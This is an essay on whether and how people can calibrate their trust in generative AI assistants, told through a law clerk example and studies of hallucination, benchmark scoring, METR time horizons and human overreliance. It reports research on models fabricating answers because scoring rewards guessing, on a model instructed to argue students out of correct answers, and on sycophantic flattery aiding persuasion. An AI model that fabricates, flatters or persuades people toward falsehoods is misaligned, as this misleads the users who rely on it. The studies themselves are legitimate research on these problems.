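If a user needs grounds for relying on a source but can seldom collect enough of them herself, developers, auditors and institutions might hold some of them for her. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes this kind of approach. According to Karnatak and colleagues, it connects the properties of individual AI systems with governance, records of where information came from, and the wider institutions through which people gain knowledge.

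Institutions can check more answers than a single user can, so they can estimate an assistant's accuracy more precisely. If the clerk checks 20 answers about recent rulings and finds 12 right, the assistant's true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be between 39 and 78 per cent. An auditor who checked 400 and found 240 right could narrow that range to between 55 and 65 per cent. At two minutes each, the 400 checks would take over thirteen hours, which is too long for one clerk, but a profession could easily spare the time.

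In *Personalized Learning with AI Tutors*, Tanchuk and Taylor (2025) argue that responsibility for trust is shared and includes a duty to improve the learning environment together. They propose five criteria for judging individuals, tools and institutions: epistemic motivation, inclusivity, accountability, accuracy and reciprocal transparency. Sharing responsibility suits AI tutors, because a student who could already judge the tutor's explanations would have little need for them. But when everyone is responsible, each party can assume that another has checked the tutor. A school may rely on the developer's tests, while the developer relies on teachers to report mistakes and the teachers assume that the school checked the tutor before buying it.

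The AI developer Anthropic takes a position close to the calibration view in *Claude’s Constitution*, its January 2026 description of how it intends its Claude models to behave. It compares relying on AI with relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people do even when they can't easily verify what they learn. Anthropic holds that such dependence can be healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust is "suitably sensitive to this reliability", and it wants Claude to help bring about these conditions.

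The passage states Anthropic's aim and is not evidence that users' trust in Claude works this way. Anthropic says in the preface that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and promises to be open about the differences. Anthropic compares relying on Claude to relying on an encyclopedia, which it says readers have good reason to expect to be accurate. That expectation is reasonable because a printed edition stays the same for years while reviewers and rival publishers look for mistakes in it. AI models still lack much of this scrutiny, because a model may be replaced before outsiders have finished testing it.

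European law assigns some of these responsibilities for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's current rules on human oversight. Providers must supply such a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much or automatically on a system's output. The Act mentions this especially for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

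The duty is to make awareness possible, so a provider could fulfil it while users went on accepting wrong answers. Awareness, like any general warning, may make users warier without helping them tell which answers are wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how difficult the awareness requirement will be to enforce. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, although there can be exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

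The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by EU safety legislation. The first date should apply to a tool that ranks résumés for recruiters. A research assistant in a private law firm is probably not high-risk, so the clerk could not rely on Article 14 even then.

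### What an outsider would need to see

Delegation gives the clerk grounds for relying on her assistant only if the people she depends on have those grounds and would tell her if the results were bad. The table shows what each party could know about the assistant and what an outsider would need to confirm it.

| | What they are well placed to know | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
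| **Developer** | When the model changes, what it can search, and which errors users report | A dated notice of every change, and error rates for each kind of question, including the poor ones |
| **Auditor** | How accurate the assistant is on questions the developer has not seen | The method, a sample of the questions with their marked answers, the version tested, and who paid |
| **Law firm** | How its staff use the answers, and which errors come to light later | A log of spot checks, including those that found nothing wrong |
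| **Clerk** | What she is asking, and how much depends on it | Whether she can tell a recent ruling from settled law, and knows what to do about each |

Karnatak and colleagues accept that commercial secrecy can prevent developers from disclosing all of this. They think that nobody should then present the system as trustworthy for high-stakes use without a substitute, such as an audit, a summary of the evidence or a way to contest the system's answers.

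An audit is a substitute only if the developer could have failed it. If an auditor has approved all 40 of the products it has examined, an outsider can't tell from the approvals whether all 40 were good or the auditor approves everything. A few published failures would help, as would a contract that prevents the developer from suppressing a report. An outsider could also look up 20 of the auditor's marked answers, chosen at random. If the auditor had marked one answer in five wrongly, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that all 20 were marked correctly.

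A firm can test its own staff in a similar way by slipping answers it knows are wrong into their work and counting how many they correct. If clerks are supposed to be the last check on the assistant and they correct only 2 out of 20, the firm has learned that this check doesn't work.

With these arrangements in place, the clerk would need to know very little herself. On her first morning, a colleague could tell her that independent testers have found the assistant dependable on settled law, that she must look up anything decided in the past year, and that the firm will tell her if the model changes. She would be relying on her colleague, who relies on the testers, without having checked anything. But unlike the clerk who liked the assistant's tone, she could tell the partner why she had accepted an answer, and she would know when to stop relying on the assistant.

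## What the reliability of a generative system is measured over

When a colleague tells the clerk that testers found the assistant dependable on settled law, somebody has already decided that settled law is a useful category. Suppose the clerk then asks the assistant about a century-old rule on contract claims that a court reinterpreted last month. The reliability figure she applies to the answer depends on how she classifies the question, even though the question and the answer stay the same. The assistant answers correctly 97.5 per cent of the time on rules that old, 60 per cent of the time where the latest decision is that recent, and 90 per cent of the time on case law overall.

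### The generality problem

Philosophers call this the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) illustrates it with Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The events in her eyes and brain that caused the belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and those events belong to many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more so. But because a window is solid, Smith is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable.

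Conee and Feldman argue that reliabilism implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified until reliabilists say which type of process counts. They set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, so that nobody can pick whichever type gives the desired verdict. The types it selects must be about as reliable as the resulting beliefs are justified. And it must not identify those types by asking whether the believer had good evidence, since that would be a different theory under the name of reliabilism.

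Everyday categories tend to fail the second condition because they are too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not the belief that it has 4,000 leaves. Narrower categories have problems too. If the category contains only the clerk's present question and answer, the assistant's reliability is either 100 per cent or zero, depending on whether the answer is right. There is also less evidence about a narrow category. If the clerk has checked five answers about recent tax rulings and found them all right, the assistant's accuracy on such questions could still plausibly be as low as 57 per cent.

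Michael Bishop replies, in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, answers that process reliabilism has a generality problem of its own. According to an overview on PhilArchive, philosophers have not agreed on a satisfactory solution. Bishop seems right at least about people who rely on a track record. An internalist clerk who cites her hundred checks must still say which new questions they cover, and a clerk who wants her trust to match the assistant's accuracy must decide which questions to measure that accuracy over.

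Writers on machine learning often leave the class of cases unspecified. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and not just as a track record. On this view, a new system can be reliable before it has a record, but someone still has to say which range is appropriate. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) similarly refers to a model's accuracy over "the relevant set of situations".

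The choice can also change which of two sources is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises this as a problem for the advice to defer to whichever is more reliable, the person or the AI system. For instance, the clerk's assistant is more reliable than she is over all 100 questions, but she may be the better source on recent rulings.

### Why the choice is harder for generative AI

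A program that looks for tumours in chest X-rays receives one kind of input and answers one question about it, so a hospital can test it on a sample of its own X-rays. The clerk may ask her assistant to find cases, draft a letter or predict how a judge will rule. Nobody has a list of everything users will ask, so testers cannot draw a fair sample of requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that people cannot foresee and track every reliability problem in general-purpose AI. It asks evaluators to specify which uses a system is and isn't meant for. That narrows the range of requests to test, but the testers still have to decide what counts as success, because a letter can contain no false statements and still be useless to the client.

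A single question can have several success rates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times in the same words, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The success rate can also change with the wording. Suppose the clerk's assistant answers a question correctly nine times in ten when she names the statute, but five in ten when she describes the client's problem. Testers who write like lawyers would report 90 per cent, which would mislead a client who typed the question in his own words.

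Tasks that look alike to people may also differ greatly for a model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model processes text in chunks of several letters, so counting letters is hard for it, though easy for a child. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, counted the letters reliably. A tester who grouped questions by their difficulty for people would misplace this one for DeepSeek-V3.

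Developers also change their models without telling users, so reliability on a class of questions has to be measured for a particular version. A user's trust will not keep up with these changes if it lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity. *A moving target* describes a related problem, "update opacity", in which users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Suppose the clerk checks 200 answers before an update and finds 95 per cent of them right, then checks 200 afterwards and finds 75 per cent right. Her combined figure of 85 per cent describes neither version. If she discards the old checks after every update, she may never have enough new ones to learn much about the current version.

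### Answers that contain many claims

An answer to a legal question may state a rule, cite several cases, say what each court decided and give a deadline. Suppose it contains 20 claims, each with a 98 per cent chance of being true, and that whether one is true has no bearing on the others. The chance that they are all true is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about one such answer in three contains at least one error. For the whole answer to have a 90 per cent chance of being free of errors, each claim would need to be about 99.5 per cent likely to be true.

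The claims in an answer are rarely independent, because an assistant that misreads a judgment may get several things wrong at once. If a developer reports that 98 per cent of claims are true, and each answer contains 20 claims, the share of answers free of errors could be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent. It would be 60 per cent if no answer contained more than one error, and 98 per cent if the claims in each answer were always all true or all false.

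The figure the clerk needs depends on what she does with the answer. If she only wants the deadline, she needs the reliability of that one claim, and an error about a case she will not cite does no harm. If she pastes the whole answer into a court brief, she needs all 20 claims to be true. She may also judge a long answer too harshly, since an answer with one false claim out of 20 is still 95 per cent true. Checking each claim separately would let her keep the true ones.

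### Tasks that take hours

AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, have a similar problem because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the evaluation organisation updates with new results, covers over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it, and fits a curve relating this time to an agent's chance of success. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in the expert's working time rather than the agent's, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

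METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its 80 per cent horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes. A user who would tolerate failure half the time could therefore give the agent two days' work, but only a morning's work if it needed to succeed four times in five.

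Even 80 per cent reliability would be too low for most legal work. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending a curve of METR's type through the two figures for Mythos Preview would give a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes, though this is only a rough illustration of how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

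METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the published gap between the two horizons is uncertain. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so the clerk could not use these results to decide how long a legal memo to give the agent.

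A 50 per cent horizon describes the average success rate across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who repeatedly gave it a task from the second group would never get a success, even though the average was about half.

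### Why common scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for the fabricated answers that Pritchard takes as evidence that generative AI is unsafe. Their explanation has two parts, one for each of two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that it will then make some errors even if the text contains none. Their proof turns a model that generates statements into one that classifies them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Roughly, they show that

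rate of errors when generating ≥ 2 × rate of errors when classifying

with corrections that are small when there are far more wrong statements than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If nothing in the training text distinguishes a true statement from a plausible false one, the model will misclassify some of them and so generate some false ones.

Birthdays are an example, because no pattern connects them to people's names. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong after this stage. Models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which appears many times. How often a ruling appears in the training text may therefore predict errors better than its date does, but the clerk cannot see that number.

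The second stage of training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think common tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may still score such an admission lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that declines to answer.

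They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering. With a confidence target of *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. On average, answering gains points only if the model's chance of being right is greater than *t*. For a target of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points. The table applies both kinds of scoring to the clerk's assistant and to a version that declines every question about recent rulings.

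| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers everything** | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| **Declines recent rulings** | 78 | 2 | 20 | 78 | 60 |

Under ordinary scoring, the developer would prefer the version that makes five times as many errors, but with the penalty, the cautious version scores much higher.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) shows that developers have an incentive to reward guessing, but not how much of today's fabrication that incentive causes. Better benchmarks might not be enough if customers also prefer guesses, and users of AVA-AI took its frequent refusals as a sign of poor quality. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that fabrication is not inevitable, because a model can decline to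 answer. But a model that declined everything would never make an error, so a developer has to report how many questions the model declines as well as how many of its answers are right.

### Recent error, confidence and abstention figures

Published error rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57 per cent of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90 per cent. The hallucination rate seems to cover only the questions the model did not answer correctly. If so, it answered about 38 of every 100 questions wrongly and declined about 5.

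On this reading, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to about 38 per cent of all the questions, and about 40 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. When it failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining nearly 90 per cent of the time. A user who already has an answer needs the 40 per cent figure, and someone who wants to know whether the model will decline when it can't answer correctly needs the 90 per cent figure. Both figures are second-hand, and neither shows how often the model fabricates in ordinary use. The test is hard, since no model had previously scored above 57 per cent. The most accurate model rarely declined, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, but one model cannot confirm it.

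If models could accurately estimate how likely each answer was to be right, the clerk would have less need of classes. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from 2023 in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, but less closely afterwards. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) reports no correlation between models' assessments of their own answers to medical questions and whether the answers were correct, although earlier researchers had reported one. Those models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may assess their answers better.

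### A statistical measure of trust

Ermilova and colleagues propose a way to assess an individual answer without knowing the right one. They compare the output of a small "student" model with that of a much larger "expert" model, and count a student's token (a word or part of a word) as correct if the expert produced the same token in the same position. They use many such comparisons to learn which patterns in the student's internal state tend to accompany agreement. They can then score each new token from the student's internal state, without the expert.

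The score therefore estimates agreement with another model. If the expert writes "The limit is six years" and the student writes "Claimants have six years", both answers are right, but all four of the student's words count as errors because none matches the expert's word in the same position. If both models invent the same case in the same words, every word counts as correct. Ermilova and colleagues write that the scores are "not factuality guarantees".

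Their mathematical guarantee is narrower still. It bounds the chance that the method accepts a token when the two models agree on it, and the chance that it rejects a token when they disagree. But a user needs to know how often the models agree on the tokens the method accepts. As with the smoke alarm whose signals were nearly all false, that also depends on how common agreement is among the questions she asks. The guarantee also assumes that new text resembles the text used to set up the method. Both the frequency of agreement and this resemblance again depend on which class of cases is chosen.

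A second step combines the scores with ordinary measures of the model's confidence and trains a classifier to predict whether a whole answer is correct. The training answers must first be labelled correct or incorrect. For programs in a very simple programming language, Ermilova and colleagues ran each program to see whether it worked. For mathematics and medicine, they used other AI models as graders. One grader judged 6,453 of 6,845 mathematics solutions correct, and another judged only 3,452 of the same solutions correct. The model's measured accuracy was therefore 94 or 50 per cent, depending on the grader. They consider the stricter grader more reliable because the other approved nearly everything.

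A simple classifier using all 15 indicators had a balanced accuracy of between 66 and 84 per cent on medical answers from four models, and 78 per cent on the programs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that the classifier identifies, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Such a classifier could help a user decide what to check. Suppose one identified 72 per cent of the right answers to the clerk's questions and 72 per cent of the wrong ones. If she looked up the answers it marked as wrong, she would check about 32 and find 7 of the 10 errors. But if she looked up the 20 answers on recent rulings instead, she would find 8.

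The mathematics results also show that such a measure can be fragile. When Ermilova and colleagues trained the classifier on one batch of problems and tested it on another from the same collection, it scored 52 per cent with one marker's labels and 50 per cent with the other's. The best of the many combinations of indicators they tried reached 78 and 57 per cent. They blame a mismatch between the batches. By the stricter marker's labels, the student solved 29 per cent of the problems in the first batch and 72 per cent in the second. The class "problems from this collection" was too broad for results on one batch to predict results on the next.

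### Whether a single answer's reliability can guide reliance

An answer has a different reliability for each class it belongs to, so the clerk cannot discover a single true figure. She can still use a figure if its class is stated. For example, an auditor could report that the current version of the assistant correctly answered 240 of 400 questions about the past year's rulings, when lawyers asked them in their usual wording and the auditor marked only the main claim. She learns much more from that than from "60 per cent reliable", and she can see when it stops applying.

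She often doesn't need to settle which class is right, either. Suppose again that a check takes two minutes and always works, and that an uncaught error wastes thirty. She should check whenever the chance of error is above about 7 per cent. For the century-old rule that a court reinterpreted last month, she should check if she uses the figure for all case law or the one for recent rulings, but not if she uses the one for settled law. Checking loses her 1.25 minutes on average if the question behaves like settled law, and not checking loses her 10 if it behaves like a recent ruling. She should therefore check unless she is at least 89 per cent confident that it behaves like settled law.

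This works because she can recognise both classes before she knows whether the answer is right, and somebody has tested the assistant on each. It does not solve Conee and Feldman's problem, because a rule that selects classes by what the user can recognise makes justification depend partly on her evidence, which their third condition is meant to prevent. She can still use reliability as a guide even if it is not what justifies her belief.

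Nobody has tested chatbots on many of the kinds of questions people ask them. If the clerk asks her assistant how a newly appointed judge is likely to view an unusual argument, its record on settled law is almost no guide to its accuracy, and there may be no ruling to look up. She can treat the answer as a suggestion and examine it on its merits, but she has no measure of reliability to justify relying on it.

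## Whether users' reliance follows the quality of generated answers

Users who haven't seen an assistant's error rates have to judge an answer by what is on the screen. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They showed 122 people answers from three language models, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, but did not show it to participants.

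When one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Participants rated the right one higher only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In signal detection terms, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and about 0.3 to 0.4 for the participants.

On multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were right more often than they were. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models' answers were uncertain. The models got only about half the questions right, so people who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions explains less of the trouble participants had telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants lacked expertise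 in the subjects, so a clerk with some legal training might do better at this.

### Length, wording and tone

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. They rated the right answer above the wrong one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations, and 57 per cent with only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Similarly, a clerk who asks for a fuller memo on a subject she doesn't know may doubt it less without having any better reason to rely on it.

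Confident wording can greatly increase how readily people rely on an AI's answer. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 participants in each experiment played a trivia game. They saw a question and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They could either rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later. In one experiment, players relied on one agent's confident openings 95 per cent of the time and on another's uncertain openings about 10 per cent of the time.

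The effect of a phrase depended on its context. Players relied on moderately confident phrases about 5 percentage points more often when the agent otherwise expressed uncertainty than when it otherwise expressed confidence. They also relied on such phrases more for mathematics (58.5 per cent) than for law (49.6 per cent), though they had no evidence that the agent was better at mathematics. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may still think of computers as good at calculation. Even if a developer matches every phrase to the model's accuracy, users may not act on the phrases as intended.

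Friendliness had a much smaller effect. When an agent began some replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", players found it considerably warmer, but their reliance on it rose by less than 2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also report that reliance differed by 30 per cent between groups of players who found the agent more or less competent. This is a correlation, so it does not show that a greeting could produce such a difference.

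These experiments do not isolate the effect of fluency. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which some participants said they considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". But people may not know what convinced them, and an answer can make sense because it is right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closer to measuring the effect of persuasive prose. They asked undergraduates 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. A language model then advised each student on five of the questions, with instructions to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true.

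In one of their experiments, the adviser's last task was to talk each of 420 students out of the right answer they had given most confidently. Their confidence in these answers averaged 95 per cent. Some students discussed the question with the adviser, while others saw only a line stating that the other answer was correct. Of those who had the discussion, 42 per cent gave up their right answer, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only the statement. This difference combines the effects of fluent writing and of having an argument at all, but the argument was for a false answer.

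### Agreement and flattery

AI systems can also persuade people by telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery correlated with successful persuasion more strongly than any other tactic did. Here too, the flattery may not have caused the persuasion, because the model may have praised people who were already starting to accept its answer.

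Sycophancy could also mislead people who judge an assistant by whether it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues describe research by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people who never learned the right answers came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Using agreement to judge an adviser is sensible if the person is usually right and the adviser reaches its answers independently.

Suppose again that the clerk and her assistant give the same wrong answer to the four questions that neither gets right. They then agree on 68 of the 100 questions, and 64 of those answers, or 94 per cent, are right. When they disagree, the assistant is right 81 per cent of the time, so its answer is more likely to be right when they agree. But if the assistant always worked out her answer and repeated it, they would agree on all 100 questions and it would be right on only 70. A clerk who judged assistants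 by agreement would prefer this one, although it would be much less accurate and could never correct her.

### Learning from an assistant's record

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn from experience how much to rely on an adviser. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, the student had little confidence, and the adviser always disagreed with the student's answer. In one experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while in another, 128 students did not. The table shows how many ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

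| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 95% | 90% |
| **Right half the time** | 80% | 88% |
| **Always wrong** | 61% | 89% |

Students who received feedback relied more on the better advisers, though most still followed one that had been wrong all four times. The adviser's record made almost no difference when students received no feedback. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed the adviser's errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good adviser.

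Students without feedback seemed to notice bad advice to some extent. They rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the always-wrong adviser an average of 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, yet they followed both equally often. They may have had doubts too weak to affect what they did, or they may have inferred the adviser's mistakes afterwards from how often they had rejected its advice.

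*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* provides further evidence of people relying on an assistant while doubting it. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and recorded what participants did as they worked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) appears to summarize the same experiment and reports 77 participants. Those who relied on the chatbot too much often pasted in whole paragraphs, did not try to understand the task first, and accepted misinformation despite hesitating over it.

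Jones's students learned from feedback which advisers to rely on, but not which of an adviser's answers to accept. In the experiment with 420 students, only some received feedback, and the adviser's final answer was always wrong. Among students who discussed the questions with an adviser that had been right until then, 67 per cent of those given feedback accepted the wrong answer, compared with 38 per cent of those without it. When the adviser had always been wrong, the figures were 21 and 48 per cent. Feedback therefore made students less likely to follow a consistently bad adviser, but more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake. Similarly, four right answers on settled law could make the clerk too ready to accept a fifth on a recent ruling.

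Some people could tell good advice from bad without any record to go on. In the first conversation of the two smaller experiments, the adviser sometimes challenged an answer that the student had given very confidently. Students then switched 84 per cent of the time when the adviser was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.8. But on the final question of the first experiment, students had little confidence in their own answers and switched slightly more often when the adviser was wrong (82 per cent) than when it was right (76 per cent), though this difference may be due to chance. The analysis of the first conversations was exploratory, but it suggests that people can judge an argument when they already know something about the subject and so least need an assistant.

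### Expressed uncertainty and general warnings

Because people respond so strongly to confident wording, developers might help them tell right answers from wrong ones by making a model sound confident only when it is likely to be right. To estimate the effect, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. Compared with people who had seen the ordinary explanations, participants in these ratings had confidence closer to the models' accuracy and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

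This was a simulation based on existing ratings, and nobody used an assistant that worked this way. If they had, participants might have learned over time to ignore the phrases, or to take "I am sure" as a reason not to check. Someone who has only the wording to go on also cannot tell right answers from wrong ones any better than the model's own confidence allows, and that confidence is sometimes higher for a wrong answer than for a right one.

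The wording of a hedge also affects reliance. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in a medical setting, where people were less likely to rely on answers hedged in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", than on answers hedged without a personal pronoun. If every answer included a first-person hedge, users would probably be warier but no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

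People can also read a general disclaimer and still accept nearly everything an adviser tells them. In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues warned all the students that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically about its advice. Without feedback, 89 per cent still followed the adviser that had been wrong every time. Because every student saw the warning, these experiments cannot show how many would have followed the adviser without it.

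### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations and links to sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of them wrong. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often, on average, participants gave the same answer as Theta, and the d′ calculated from these averages.

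| | Theta right | Theta wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| **With explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| **With sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| **With both** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The figures are negative because Kim and colleagues used only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. As a result, Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

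Explanations made participants more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. They made participants slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones when there were no sources, and slightly worse when there were. Sources made participants more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But participants who saw sources were also more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

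The improvement was also much smaller than in the invented example of the clerk. Sources alone cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78 to 68 per cent in this experiment, whereas checkable sources cut the clerk's from 85 to 30 per cent. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but opened none. More careful participants may have been more likely to open links, so this difference may overstate how much the links helped. People who opened a link still gave the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time in these cases, though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

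As with the clerk's original assistant, better discrimination does not always lead to more right answers. In this experiment, participants given only sources got about 53 per cent of the questions right, and those given only explanations got 48 per cent. If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have got 72 per cent right with explanations alone, 69 per cent with sources alone and 74 per cent with both.

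Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants accepted wrong answers 83 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70 per cent of the time when it was not. The contradictions were unplanned and occurred in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so something else about those questions may have made people suspicious. Even so, participants usually accepted answers they could have rejected by reading the explanations closely. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions.

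*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier experiment, also found that help with checking can leave people overconfident. Participants judged whether claims were true using a model's explanations, retrieved passages or both. When they were wrong, their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Earlier attempts to calibrate trust

Many researchers tried to improve people's reliance on automation before chatbots became common. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies. Some researchers taught people about a system before they used it, some displayed its confidence or explained its decisions during use, and others gave feedback afterwards. Explanations and feedback had mixed results. Confidence displays often helped, but some also added to people's workload.

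Telling people where a system fails produced one of the better results. In a study of self-driving vehicles by Khastgir and others, people who learned what the vehicles could and couldn't do trusted them more, whether the vehicles were highly capable or not. They also had fewer accidents with the less capable vehicles. People who know a system's limits can therefore doubt it less and use it better. A colleague who tells the clerk to look up recent rulings gives her similar help.

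Another approach is to step in only when someone seems to be relying on a system too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada showed people a cue when they used a system that was likely to be wrong, or ignored one that was likely to be right. People who got these cues did better than those who saw information about the system's performance all the time. To use this method with a chatbot, a developer would need a good estimate of whether each answer was right and a way to tell whether the user was about to rely on it.

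Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. In a 2021 paper that Zhou and colleagues cite, Zana Buçinca and two co-authors reported that such steps, which they called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance. Wischnewski and colleagues also mention a study in which making users critically assess a system improved calibration. But such a step may only make people less willing to accept any advice, so researchers also need to report how often people accept right answers. All the students in the study by Jones and colleagues had committed to an answer before they heard any advice, and many still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Committing first may still have helped, since the study had no comparison group that heard the advice first.

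### Language models as the relying party

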